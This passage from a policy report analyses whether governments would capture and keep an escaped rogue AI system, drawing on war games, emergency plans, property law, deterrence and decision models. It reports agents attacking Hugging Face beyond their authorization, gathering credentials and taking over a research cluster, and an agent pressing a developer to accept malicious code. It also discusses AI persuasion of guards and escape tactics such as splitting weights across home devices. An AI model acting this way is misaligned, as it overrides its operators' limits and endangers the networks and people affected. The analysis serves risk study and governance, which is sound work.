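Thierer also doubts that OpenAI's agents did anything rogue. He describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it", finding security flaws along the way. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) instead uses the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

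OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the attack. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI had trained the agents in a way that rewarded persistence, then set them problems that may have had no solution, and they looked for the answers elsewhere.

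The agents did more than OpenAI told them to do. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead to get the solution. Some turned from their own tasks to collecting passwords and access for the group. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking on the mistaken assumption that the test also checked how they had found it. In Britain, nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It is fair to call all of this behavior "rogue" if the word means that a system is outside its operators' control, but misleading if it suggests malice.

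How advisers describe a dangerous AI system could affect a government's decision about capturing it. Few ministers would connect a system to their own networks if they thought it was malicious. If their advisers say that it only followed a badly written instruction, ministers may conclude that it will be an ordinary tool once someone gives it a better instruction, and so underestimate the risk of escape.

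Better instructions might help, but the behaviour appeared when agents faced hacking problems they could not solve, and an intelligence agency would want a captured system to work on such problems. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies. The agency could also become a target. On 19 July, while OpenAI was still investigating the alert, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

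## What exercises, emergency plans and legal proposals say about capturing an AI system

More than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, current and former American officials discussed a much larger emergency of that kind in a series of exercises at RAND. Since then, one researcher has published a plan for responding to such incidents, and a law professor has proposed rules for deciding who owns an AI system that nobody claims. None of this work is mainly about a state that wants to keep a rogue system for itself, but all of it allows for that possibility.

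### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

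The story had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

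The participants' advice depended heavily on whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should act to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted the United States to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Once they knew about the agents, participants in all four runs wanted to work with China, and they thought a private channel set up in advance would help. In all four runs they also wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

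Participants raised capture because they wanted to understand what they were fighting. The government would need the technical skill to capture and analyse versions of the model quickly. Many participants noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and some suggested a partnership with AI developers. Smith and colleagues do not say in how many runs capture came up, and they do not report anyone proposing to use a captured version for anything other than analysis.

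This is weak evidence of what a government would do with a captured system. The exercise was designed to collect ideas about useful capabilities, and participants could ask for one without giving anything up. Nobody had to choose between capturing a system and deleting it. The agents had also spread everywhere by then, so another escape would have added little harm, which made capture look safer than it usually would.

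The participants in the published scenario also never had to deal with another government that was keeping a copy. That would have been a useful test, because their wish to study a copy conflicts with their wish for a joint shutdown. If American officials want a copy to study, Chinese officials will presumably want one for the same reasons. The two governments would then be planning a joint shutdown while each held a copy that it might want to conceal. RAND intends to run the scenario again with more developed options. In the second turn, RAND could tell the participants that Chinese engineers are running a version in a laboratory and calling it research.

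### What investigators could learn from a copy

The participants had good reasons to want a copy. They most needed to know who had caused the attack, and the weights could help identify them. A model adapted from another usually keeps very similar weights, so investigators could compare the captured file with published models and ask companies to check it against their private ones. The instructions in a running copy might also reveal whether someone had ordered the attack. This information is worth a considerable risk if the alternative is blaming China by mistake.

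Defenders could also run a captured copy against replicas of their own networks, see how it gets in, and close those routes before other copies try them.

Capturing a copy instead of deleting it could also help investigators find the others. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue system that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the system when governments relax their emergency measures. Investigators would find the pieces more easily if they had the complete weights to compare them with, and a captured running copy might contain the passwords for the devices.

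These arguments are weaker when the developer is known and cooperative. The developer already has the weights and understands the model better than anyone else, so a foreign government could give it the logs and the contents of working memory and delete the rest. The government has a stronger reason to keep a copy if the developer is unknown, if the system has changed since it escaped, or if the developer is in a rival country whose findings the government would not believe. Unfortunately, a rival's AI is also the kind a government would most like to have.

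### Where study turns into use

As in Soviet germ research, defence and exploitation could involve the same experiments, and the difference is often who receives the results. If the laboratory discovers a flaw that the system uses to enter hospital networks, it can help defend them by telling the software's maker. If it instead passes the flaw to its own country's hackers, it is using the system as a weapon, even if the system never leaves its isolated machine. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs the same choice between disclosing a flaw and exploiting it.

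A plan to fight the rogue system with another AI is harder to classify. In every run of the RAND exercise, at least some participants thought defending against AI attacks would probably require AI. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the exercise, has separately proposed a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down a rogue system and remove it from infected computers. Gruetzemacher points out that this AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Engineers in a hurry might well build it from the captured system, which could already break into computers and hide there. They would then release a modified rogue AI onto the world's networks for an entirely defensive purpose.

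A government that wanted only to investigate a captured system could commit to running it only on disconnected machines, listing its research questions in advance, and setting a date for deleting the copy. Connecting the system to an outside network or training it to do a job would count as use, whatever the purpose. Someone outside the laboratory would need to enforce these limits, because the researchers will always have another question the system might answer.

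### An emergency plan without a deadline

Gruetzemacher wants different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. For accidents, such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems, he wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system resists people, he wants responders to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

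He sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks, cloud computing and robots. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could cause a catastrophe of its own. As a rough rule, responders should use a class of measures only when the incident is doing about as much damage as those measures would.

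A rogue system in one foreign data centre would normally be a Class 0 incident. In Gruetzemacher's example of a mild incident, an agent in a data centre spreads malware that exploits many unknown flaws. The responders detect this, shut down that copy of the agent, and then either stop evaluating the model or continue in a more secure environment. This is reasonable advice for a developer, but a foreign government could follow it and still keep the model for years, describing it as awaiting evaluation.

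In more serious incidents, the plan lets a contained system survive until responders neutralise it, but sets no deadline for doing so. A deadline may be unnecessary if containing the system means turning off a country's networks, because everyone will want the emergency to end. But containing a system in one locked room causes almost no disruption, so a government that would like to keep it is under very little pressure to neutralise it.

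The plan was not written for a government with this motive. Gruetzemacher lists the need for international coordination among the most important subjects he left out. He notes that no country could manage a widely distributed system without getting other countries' help or violating their sovereignty. To deal with a captor, the plan would need a deadline for neutralising the system and someone other than the captor to confirm that this had been done. It would also need an agreed threshold for declaring an emergency, because without one a captor could deny that there was an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

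### Giving an ownerless AI to its captor

The proposal most favourable to capture comes from property law. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers AI systems that can earn money and run indefinitely after losing any traceable connection to an owner. He worries mainly about the economic effects. For example, an ownerless program that prepared people's tax returns could undercut its competitors because nobody would pay tax on its income.

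Under Fagan's rules, an AI traceable to its creator generally belongs to the creator. An untraceable AI on a server that only one person or company uses belongs to the server's owner. If an untraceable AI is in the cloud, it generally belongs to whoever first takes custody of it and gains decrypted access to its code. Fagan compares this to the old rule that a wild animal belongs to the person who catches it. A captured animal that escapes and stays free for too long becomes wild again, and he thinks courts would probably treat a lost AI the same way.

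Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer a bounty to the first person who eliminates or takes custody of a malicious AI that is good at hiding. He opposes giving the government automatic ownership, because a legal claim would not give it control of a system it had not yet caught, and without competitors it would have less reason to hurry. The government could still join the hunt. Anti-hacking laws would have to change so that private hunters could take part.

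Within one country, the strongest part of this idea is that the new owner becomes liable for what the AI does. In the inequality for capture, liability raises s, the share of the harm that the captor counts as its own. The bounty is less convincing, because a hunter who finds a system worth 10 to him could delete it and collect a reward of 5, or take custody of it, collect the same 5 and keep the system. A higher reward for deletion would fix this only if the hunter could prove he had kept no copy.

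Fagan's rules were not written for relations between states, and they work much worse there. A foreign court would struggle to make a government pay damages for an AI it had captured, so s would stay low and the most useful part of the proposal would disappear. The captor would also have a reason not to look hard for the creator, since under these rules it could keep only an untraceable system. Owning the server would further strengthen its claim. Most of the systems worth capturing in 2026 would be traceable. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for its agents within ten days of their attack on Hugging Face, and under Fagan's rules they would have remained OpenAI's property.

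First possession also settles disputes about animals better than disputes about software, because only one hunter can take a particular elk, while several governments could each capture a copy of the same AI. Fagan admits that a race wastes the losers' effort. In a race to capture a dangerous AI, the winner's haste could do more harm than that waste, because the easiest way to be first is to spend less time on containment.

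### Making a captured copy less useful

If states cannot rely on law to stop one another from keeping a rogue AI system, they could try to make keeping one less valuable. Developers could start by encrypting the model's weights and releasing the key only to approved hardware, so that a thief who took the stored file could not run it.

Encryption protects a file better than it protects a running system. A computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so a rogue system already running in a foreign data centre must have got past the encryption. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that someone might extract weights even from secure hardware, for example by measuring physical signals the chips give off as they run. He notes that this would be much easier for a developer with the hardware in its own building than for an outsider. A state that had seized the hardware would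 have a similar advantage.

Encryption can still deter a state by making it less likely that the state could read a captured copy. In the made-up example from the start of the report, the system was worth 10 and an escape would cost the state 100. At a 5% risk of escape, a readable copy has a net value of 4.5. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and encryption leaves a 20% chance of reading the weights. The expected return is 0.9, which is less than the cost, so the state would not try. At a 50% chance, the return would be 2.25 and it would try. Encryption would do most to discourage states with weak intelligence services, because they would be less likely to get past it.

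With remote wiping, the developer could send a command to erase an escaped copy. But disconnecting the machine, a captor's sensible first step, would also block the command. The developer could instead require hardware that stops working unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Barnett recommends something similar for new AI chips, which would have to prove their location to function. A captor could get around this by moving the weights to older or smuggled chips. Wiping also destroys evidence that investigators need, and a hacker who learned the command could use it against the developer's own computers.

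Two rival governments could also hold the system jointly, for instance by splitting the key so that neither could run it alone. This would require only a little trust between them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China in which inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. Such an agreement would be politically very difficult, but inspectors with that access could also guard a jointly held system.

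The main weakness of joint custody is that it covers only the copy both governments know about. Either government could make another before the inspectors arrived. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that only a few are needed to run it. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters equivalent to up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at around 1 terabyte. A state could therefore run a secret copy of a model that size without exceeding the chip limit.

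Deleting the captured copy in front of foreign witnesses would run into the same problem. Barnett says nobody yet knows how to verify that model weights have been deleted, even when the developer wants to prove it. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and saves many earlier versions, and someone may have taken a copy before the monitoring began. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. The difficulty of verifying deletion supports his case for never training such models, but he is right that it is difficult.

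Cryptography doesn't yet offer a way to prove that a government has deleted a model's weights. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model has "unlearned" particular data without revealing its weights. The proof can assure users that later answers come from the corrected model, but it doesn't cover the physical deletion of the old weights. Witnessed deletion would still be useful because it would force a cheating government to tell a specific lie, which a defector could later expose, as Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet germ programme.

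Finally, the captor could share the logs, the flaws it found and its detection methods with other countries, which would make sole possession of the system worth less. If sharing cut the system's value from 10 to 4, the highest risk of escape that the state would accept would fall from about 9% to 3.8%. Sharing would also answer the good-faith argument for capture, since a government could get the results of an investigation without holding a copy.

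But a captor could share only some of its findings and keep the valuable ones secret, and nobody could check without their own copy of the system. Even full disclosure would be risky, because a description of how the system breaks into networks would help attackers as well as defenders. It would be safer for the developer to investigate the system and let foreign specialists take part, so that fewer states had a reason to want a copy. This would work only if the specialists could run their own tests, and the developer's government might not let a rival's experts do that.

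### Would threats of sabotage deter a captor?

Hendrycks and colleagues call their theory of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would dare seek AI dominance, because its rivals would disable the project. Those rivals might secretly degrade the training of a model, attack the computers openly, or as a last resort bomb the data centre. The same threats might seem useful against a state that captures a rogue system and refuses to give it up.

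But these threats suit large projects that take months and are hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a system is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. A captor's rivals would lack both. They could not easily tell which building held the model or use a cyberattack to reach a disconnected computer. They also could not sabotage the training, because the developer would already have finished it.

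That would leave mostly military force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A captured model in a basement would have much of that resistance from the start. The threat would also be hard to believe. The United States did not bomb a drone that crashed in Iran, so a nuclear-armed captor might reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre in one of its cities.

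If the captor believed a threat of attack, it could hurry. Its obvious defence would be to copy the weights to several sites beforehand, but each extra site would add a chance of failure. If each site had a 2% chance of failure, five independent sites would have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, above the 9% limit in the first example. The captor might accept the extra risk for fear of losing the system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. The captor would also want results before the attack came, so it might connect the system to other networks before it finished testing.

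The threatening state would also be in a hurry. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system has not yet set up backup copies and still depends on computers that responders can identify. An attack during that period would have the best chance of destroying the system, but would leave almost no time to ask the foreign government what it intended to do. A government that meant to switch the system off could be attacked while its officials were still looking for the building that housed it.

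Rivals' threats would probably be better at deterring large-scale use of a captured AI system than possession of it. A state that wanted to run many thousands of copies, or train a stronger model from the captured one, would need a large data centre, which rivals could find and damage. Rivals could threaten to act against such a facility but not against a small investigation that admitted foreign inspectors. The captor could still hide a copy, but it would have less reason to scatter the weights or rush its tests. Rivals could also threaten to cut off the captor's supply of advanced chips, which would hinder its plans without giving anyone a reason to bomb a building that contained a rogue AI.

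## How overconfidence in containment and the value of the prize act together

A government might keep a dangerous AI system because the system is worth the risk, or because officials think the risk is smaller than it is. These causes are hard to separate in practice, since a valuable system gives officials both a reason to accept more danger and a motive to underestimate it.

### The cases side by side

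| What the holder kept | What it gained | What it believed about the danger | Did containment hold? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bombers (Soviet Union) | 847 copies, about what Stalin wanted | Little to fear | Nothing could escape | The United States |
| RQ-170 drone (Iran) | Its shape, but apparently not its stealth | Soldiers may have feared a self-destruct charge | Nothing could escape | Mostly the United States |
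| German specialists (United States) | A head start in rocketry | Officials rated some men as threats, then replaced the reports | Largely | Camp survivors denied justice |
| Unit 731 data (United States) | No known weapon, vaccine or treatment | Some officials feared embarrassment | Nothing escaped | Victims' families |
| Germ weapons after 1972 (Soviet Union) | Little military value | Unknown, because the files are secret | No, at least 66 people died at Sverdlovsk | Mostly local people |
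| Smallpox virus (United States and Russia) | Research, mainly on drugs | A small risk, reviewed every few years | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Nobody so far |
| EternalBlue (NSA) | More than five years of intelligence | Staff knew that losing it could be disastrous | No | Mostly companies and hospitals abroad |
| Shellfish toxin (CIA staff) | Nothing in five years | Little sign of worry | Yes | Nobody |

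Only the last four rows offer much evidence about containment. It failed for the Soviet germs and EternalBlue, which their holders mass-produced or used against real targets. It held for the toxin, which stayed in a freezer, and for the smallpox virus, which researchers use in two inspected laboratories. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit the earlier point that a captured AI system is safest as a sealed file and becomes more dangerous as its captor makes more use of it.

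The column on beliefs has the weakest evidence. Only the files on German specialists show officials revising a judgement of danger because the original would have blocked their plans. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often states deceive themselves about the risk.

### A larger prize makes more risk acceptable

In the made-up example above, an escape would do harm of 100 to the state and 1,000 to the world. The state should accept a risk of escape of at most about 9% if the system is worth 10 to it, and about 33% if the system is worth 50. At these limits, the expected harm to the world is about 91 and 333, respectively.

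A larger prize also gives the state more reason to pay for good containment, because it loses the prize if the system escapes. Each percentage point of escape risk reduces the expected value of capture by 1.1 when the system is worth 10, and by 1.5 when it is worth 50. The state should therefore pay up to 36% more for the same improvement in safety. But the risk it will accept has more than tripled, so the extra spending may not offset its greater tolerance for risk.

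### The most useful systems are the hardest to hold

An intelligence agency would want a system that can find unknown software flaws, work for days without supervision and adapt when a plan fails. Those abilities would also help the system escape, so the value V and the risk of escape p are likely to rise together, which was not true of a bomber.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap* about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that if the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would threaten that state's survival, because the system could overwhelm any army. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive lead would probably require very rapid progress, and methods of control might not keep up. No system captured this year would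 be that powerful, but the same reasoning applies less strongly to weaker systems.

The table below gives made-up figures for three systems of increasing ability, with the harm from an escape held constant.

| Value to the state | Risk of escape | Highest acceptable risk | State's expected net gain | Expected harm to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9.1% | 4.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 15% | 16.7% | 2 | 150 |
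| 50 | 30% | 33.3% | 5 | 300 |

The state should capture all three. It gains only slightly more from the most capable system than from the least capable, but the expected harm to the world is six times as great.

This result assumes the harm stays constant, but Katzke and Futerman would expect it to grow. If the harm to the state from an escape by the most capable system were 500 instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk would fall back to 9.1%. A state that knew the real risk was 30% would then disable the system. Growing danger can therefore deter a state from capturing the most powerful systems, but only if its officials recognise the danger.

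### A captive that can argue with its keepers

A captured system could also try to persuade the people guarding it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how persuasive AI models and skilled people are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 and since revised. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

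The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

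AI persuasion also worked when money was at stake. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

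Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developers', could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their participants were paid strangers with nothing to guard, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. A guard who knew they were talking to an AI, and expected it to argue for more freedom, would probably be harder to persuade. In the British tests of July 2026, an agent pressed a software developer to accept malicious code but did not succeed.

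A guard, however, might talk to the system every day for a year. A single conversation with the AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 points, but the effect fell to 1.9 points after five to ten months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect strong.

These results suggest some easy precautions. A captor could limit the system to short, slow replies and keep the officials who decide how it is contained from talking to it. It could also wait several months before acting on any proposal to relax the barriers. But an agency that wants thousands of lines of code or a detailed analysis cannot get them from a system limited to 50 words at a time, so the precautions would make the system less useful as well as less persuasive.

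### When officials want the answer to be yes

Suppose the state gains 10 if it captures the system and contains it, but loses 100 if the system escapes. If the state believes the risk of escape is 5%, it expects a net gain of 4.5. When the risk is really 20%, the expected result is a loss of 12.

With a system worth 50, the same mistake would not change the decision. The true expected gain would be 20, so a state with perfect information would capture the system too. Overconfidence changes the decision when the true risk is above the acceptable limit but officials persuade themselves that it is below.

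With a larger prize, a smaller error is enough to make capture look worthwhile, even if the prize doesn't affect anyone's judgement. Suppose the true risk is 40%. If the system is worth 10, officials have to underestimate the risk by about 31 percentage points before capture looks worthwhile, but if it is worth 50, an underestimate of about 7 points is enough. If officials also become more optimistic as the prize grows, as the recruiters of German scientists seem to have done, the two effects add up.

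Some experimental evidence suggests that confident people make more aggressive decisions. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe networked war games that several of them had run for a study published in 2006. The players acted as political leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, were overconfident about their chances of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The researchers acknowledged that people in a competitive game may simply have been trying to win.

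In their 2012 study, Johnson and colleagues therefore asked 130 male students and university employees in California how they would respond, as American president, to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, participants could make a concession, negotiate or use force, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. More confident participants chose more aggressive policies. The researchers stress that they measured confidence, not overconfidence, because nobody can know how an imaginary crisis would have ended.

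The participants rated the policy they had already chosen, so some of them may have wanted to use force and only then found reasons to expect success. That would weaken the claim that confidence causes aggression. But officials might make a similar mistake with a captured AI system, wanting it first and then finding reasons to think it safe.

A cabinet is very different from these volunteers. Governments have specialists, rivalry between departments and time to reconsider, which could correct an individual's optimism, but *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which describes a computer model of war, cites research suggesting that such biases get worse in groups, organisations and states. Neither of the experiments by Johnson and colleagues tested whether a bigger prize makes people more overconfident, which is the link that matters most here.

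### How often careful laboratories fail

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs probably provide the best figures on how often trained people fail to contain something. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that a survey covering 2000 to 2021 found 309 laboratory infections and accidental escapes, eight of them fatal. Mistakes in following procedures accounted for 69.3%. The virus that causes SARS, which killed hundreds of people in the 2003 epidemic, later escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. The Taiwanese laboratory was in the highest safety category.

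Experience does not prevent all such mistakes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which someone became infected. Most of those infected were highly educated and had worked with germs for years. Laboratories mostly employ such people, so this does not show that experts are more careless than beginners.

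The infection rate for individual laboratory workers is low. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories sent the authorities 639 reports of possible releases of the most tightly regulated germs and toxins, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. About 10,600 people had permission to work with these materials in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, roughly one worker in 6,800 became infected each year. At that rate, a laboratory with 50 such workers would have about a 0.7% chance of an infection each year, or 7% over ten years.

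The true figures are probably higher, because laboratories do not report every accident. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes all earlier lists of accidents as incomplete, partly because they rely on self-reporting.

A laboratory can have an accident even if its staff estimated the risk correctly, so none of this proves that they were overconfident. But low accident rates make overconfidence hard to correct. A laboratory with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident for ten years, and one with a 0.2% risk has a 98% chance. Ten safe years are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory has the lower risk, although its managers will naturally take them as proof of good work.

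Most germ releases do no harm because the germ reaches nobody or the infected person does not pass it on. But a captured AI system that got out could look for other computers to copy itself to. It could also behave well until it found a way out, so a long record of safety would be even less reassuring than it is with germs.

### The most optimistic government decides

If copies of the system reach several countries rather than one, each government judges for itself whether capture is safe, and one mistake may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 20 governments each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging capture safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance that at least one gets it wrong and tries to capture the system.

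*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem using several people or states who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates whether the action would do good, with some random error. If the action is actually harmful, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each one's chance of wrongly approving the action and N is the number of people or states.

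Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%, even though none of them is biased or selfish.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. He reportedly said "a few rabbits could do little harm", but they became a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

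The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winning bidder, who may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could act alone make a similar allowance by asking what it would mean if they were the only ones who thought the action was a good idea.

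For a captured AI system, the allowance could be large. Suppose systems are equally likely to be safe or unsafe to hold, and a government's tests pass 80% of the safe ones and 5% of the unsafe ones. A system that passes is about 94% likely to be safe. If the same system has failed equally good tests by two other governments, that probability drops to about 41%. A government could ignore their results if it knew they had disabled the system for some other reason, such as a lack of computers to run it.

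The 64% figure is an illustration and is probably too high for most real incidents. Only governments with the model's weights on their territory can choose to capture it, and if there are three of them, the chance falls to about 14%. Their mistakes would also not be fully independent, because they would read the same research and might use the same tests. If all 20 governments always made the same mistake together, the chance of any capture would be only 5%, but if it happened, all 20 would capture the system at once.

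States also act mostly for themselves, unlike the people in Bostrom and colleagues' model, who act for the common good. Because the curse affects even those people, replacing selfish governments with well-meaning ones would not be enough to prevent it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, voting, or leaving the decision to an agreed authority. But they note that international law often has no relevant rules, and that following national laws recreates the problem, because the most permissive country decides. Governments would also have to admit having copies of an AI system before they could vote on what to do with them. And an agreement to delete every copy would fail if one government kept its copy, even if 19 others deleted theirs.

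Bostrom and colleagues concede that, historically, people who acted against the majority may have done more good than harm. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this concession. The concession is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is a weak defence of capturing a dangerous AI system, because Ellsberg gave information to the public at his own risk, whereas a state that captures such a system keeps the benefit and puts everyone else at risk.

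### How competition encourages haste

Governments that knew of each other's copies might also rush. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would push states to move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable. They cite a formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can finish sooner by neglecting safety. In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger.

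In a simpler made-up example, two rival states each hold a copy of the system after a capture and can test it carefully or quickly. Being first to use it is worth 20 and being second is worth −20. If both test at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. The expected harm from an escape is 5 after careful testing and 15 after quick testing.

If both states are careful, each expects a payoff of −5. If both hurry, each expects −15. If only one hurries, it expects 5 and the other expects −25. Each state does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

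If both states believed that quick testing left an expected harm of 35 instead of 15, each would expect to lose more by hurrying than the 20 it would gain, and neither would hurry. Two overconfident states that put the harm at 15 would still race even if it were really 35, so competition does more damage when both sides are overconfident.

States that are not great powers can face this pressure too. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that governments in smaller wars might use AI early because they expect a decisive advantage, which could make a loss of control harder to notice and stop. They call this one of the most speculative parts of their analysis, and it depends on such governments obtaining highly capable systems.

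### When a state with accurate estimates still captures the system

A state may take such a risk even without overconfidence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control of it. The US government believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it would consider any result of that as bad as losing control of its own. A government that puts its survival first would choose the 10% risk, even knowing that this endangers humanity.

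A state could keep an escaped system because it fears that a rival has a copy. Better estimates of the danger would not change that decision. The state would need some assurance that its rival did not have a copy, or could not do much with one.

Katzke and Futerman think states could be assured that their rivals aren't building superintelligence, because a project to build it would be large and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. If two rival states each preferred that neither build it, inspections could give both the confidence to hold back. A captured copy of an AI system would be much easier to hide than such a project.

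But a government can also be wrong about its rival. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this helped to start the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An agency that wants to keep an AI system could exaggerate a rival's progress as easily as it could understate the danger of the system escaping.

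### Fear of a trap

States may also be too cautious. A government that finds a powerful AI system in one of its data centres might suspect that a rival put it there to spy on whoever studied it, or to give them false information. Its security service would have good reason to assume this.

Suppose the true risk of escape is 5%, but fear of a trap leads officials to estimate 30%. If the system is worth 10, they forgo an expected gain of 4.5 by not capturing it. In the earlier example, the opposite mistake of estimating 5% when the true risk was 20% gave the state an expected loss of 12. The difference is even greater for other countries, because too much caution spares them an expected harm of 50 while too much confidence exposes them to 200. The main drawback of excessive caution is that nobody studies the system, which could matter if other copies are still loose.

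There is little evidence that fear of a trap would prevent a capture. If the Iranian engineer told the truth, the soldiers who found the American drone feared that it might explode and approached it anyway. Fear would also be more likely to stop a government from running a captured system than to make it delete the weights.
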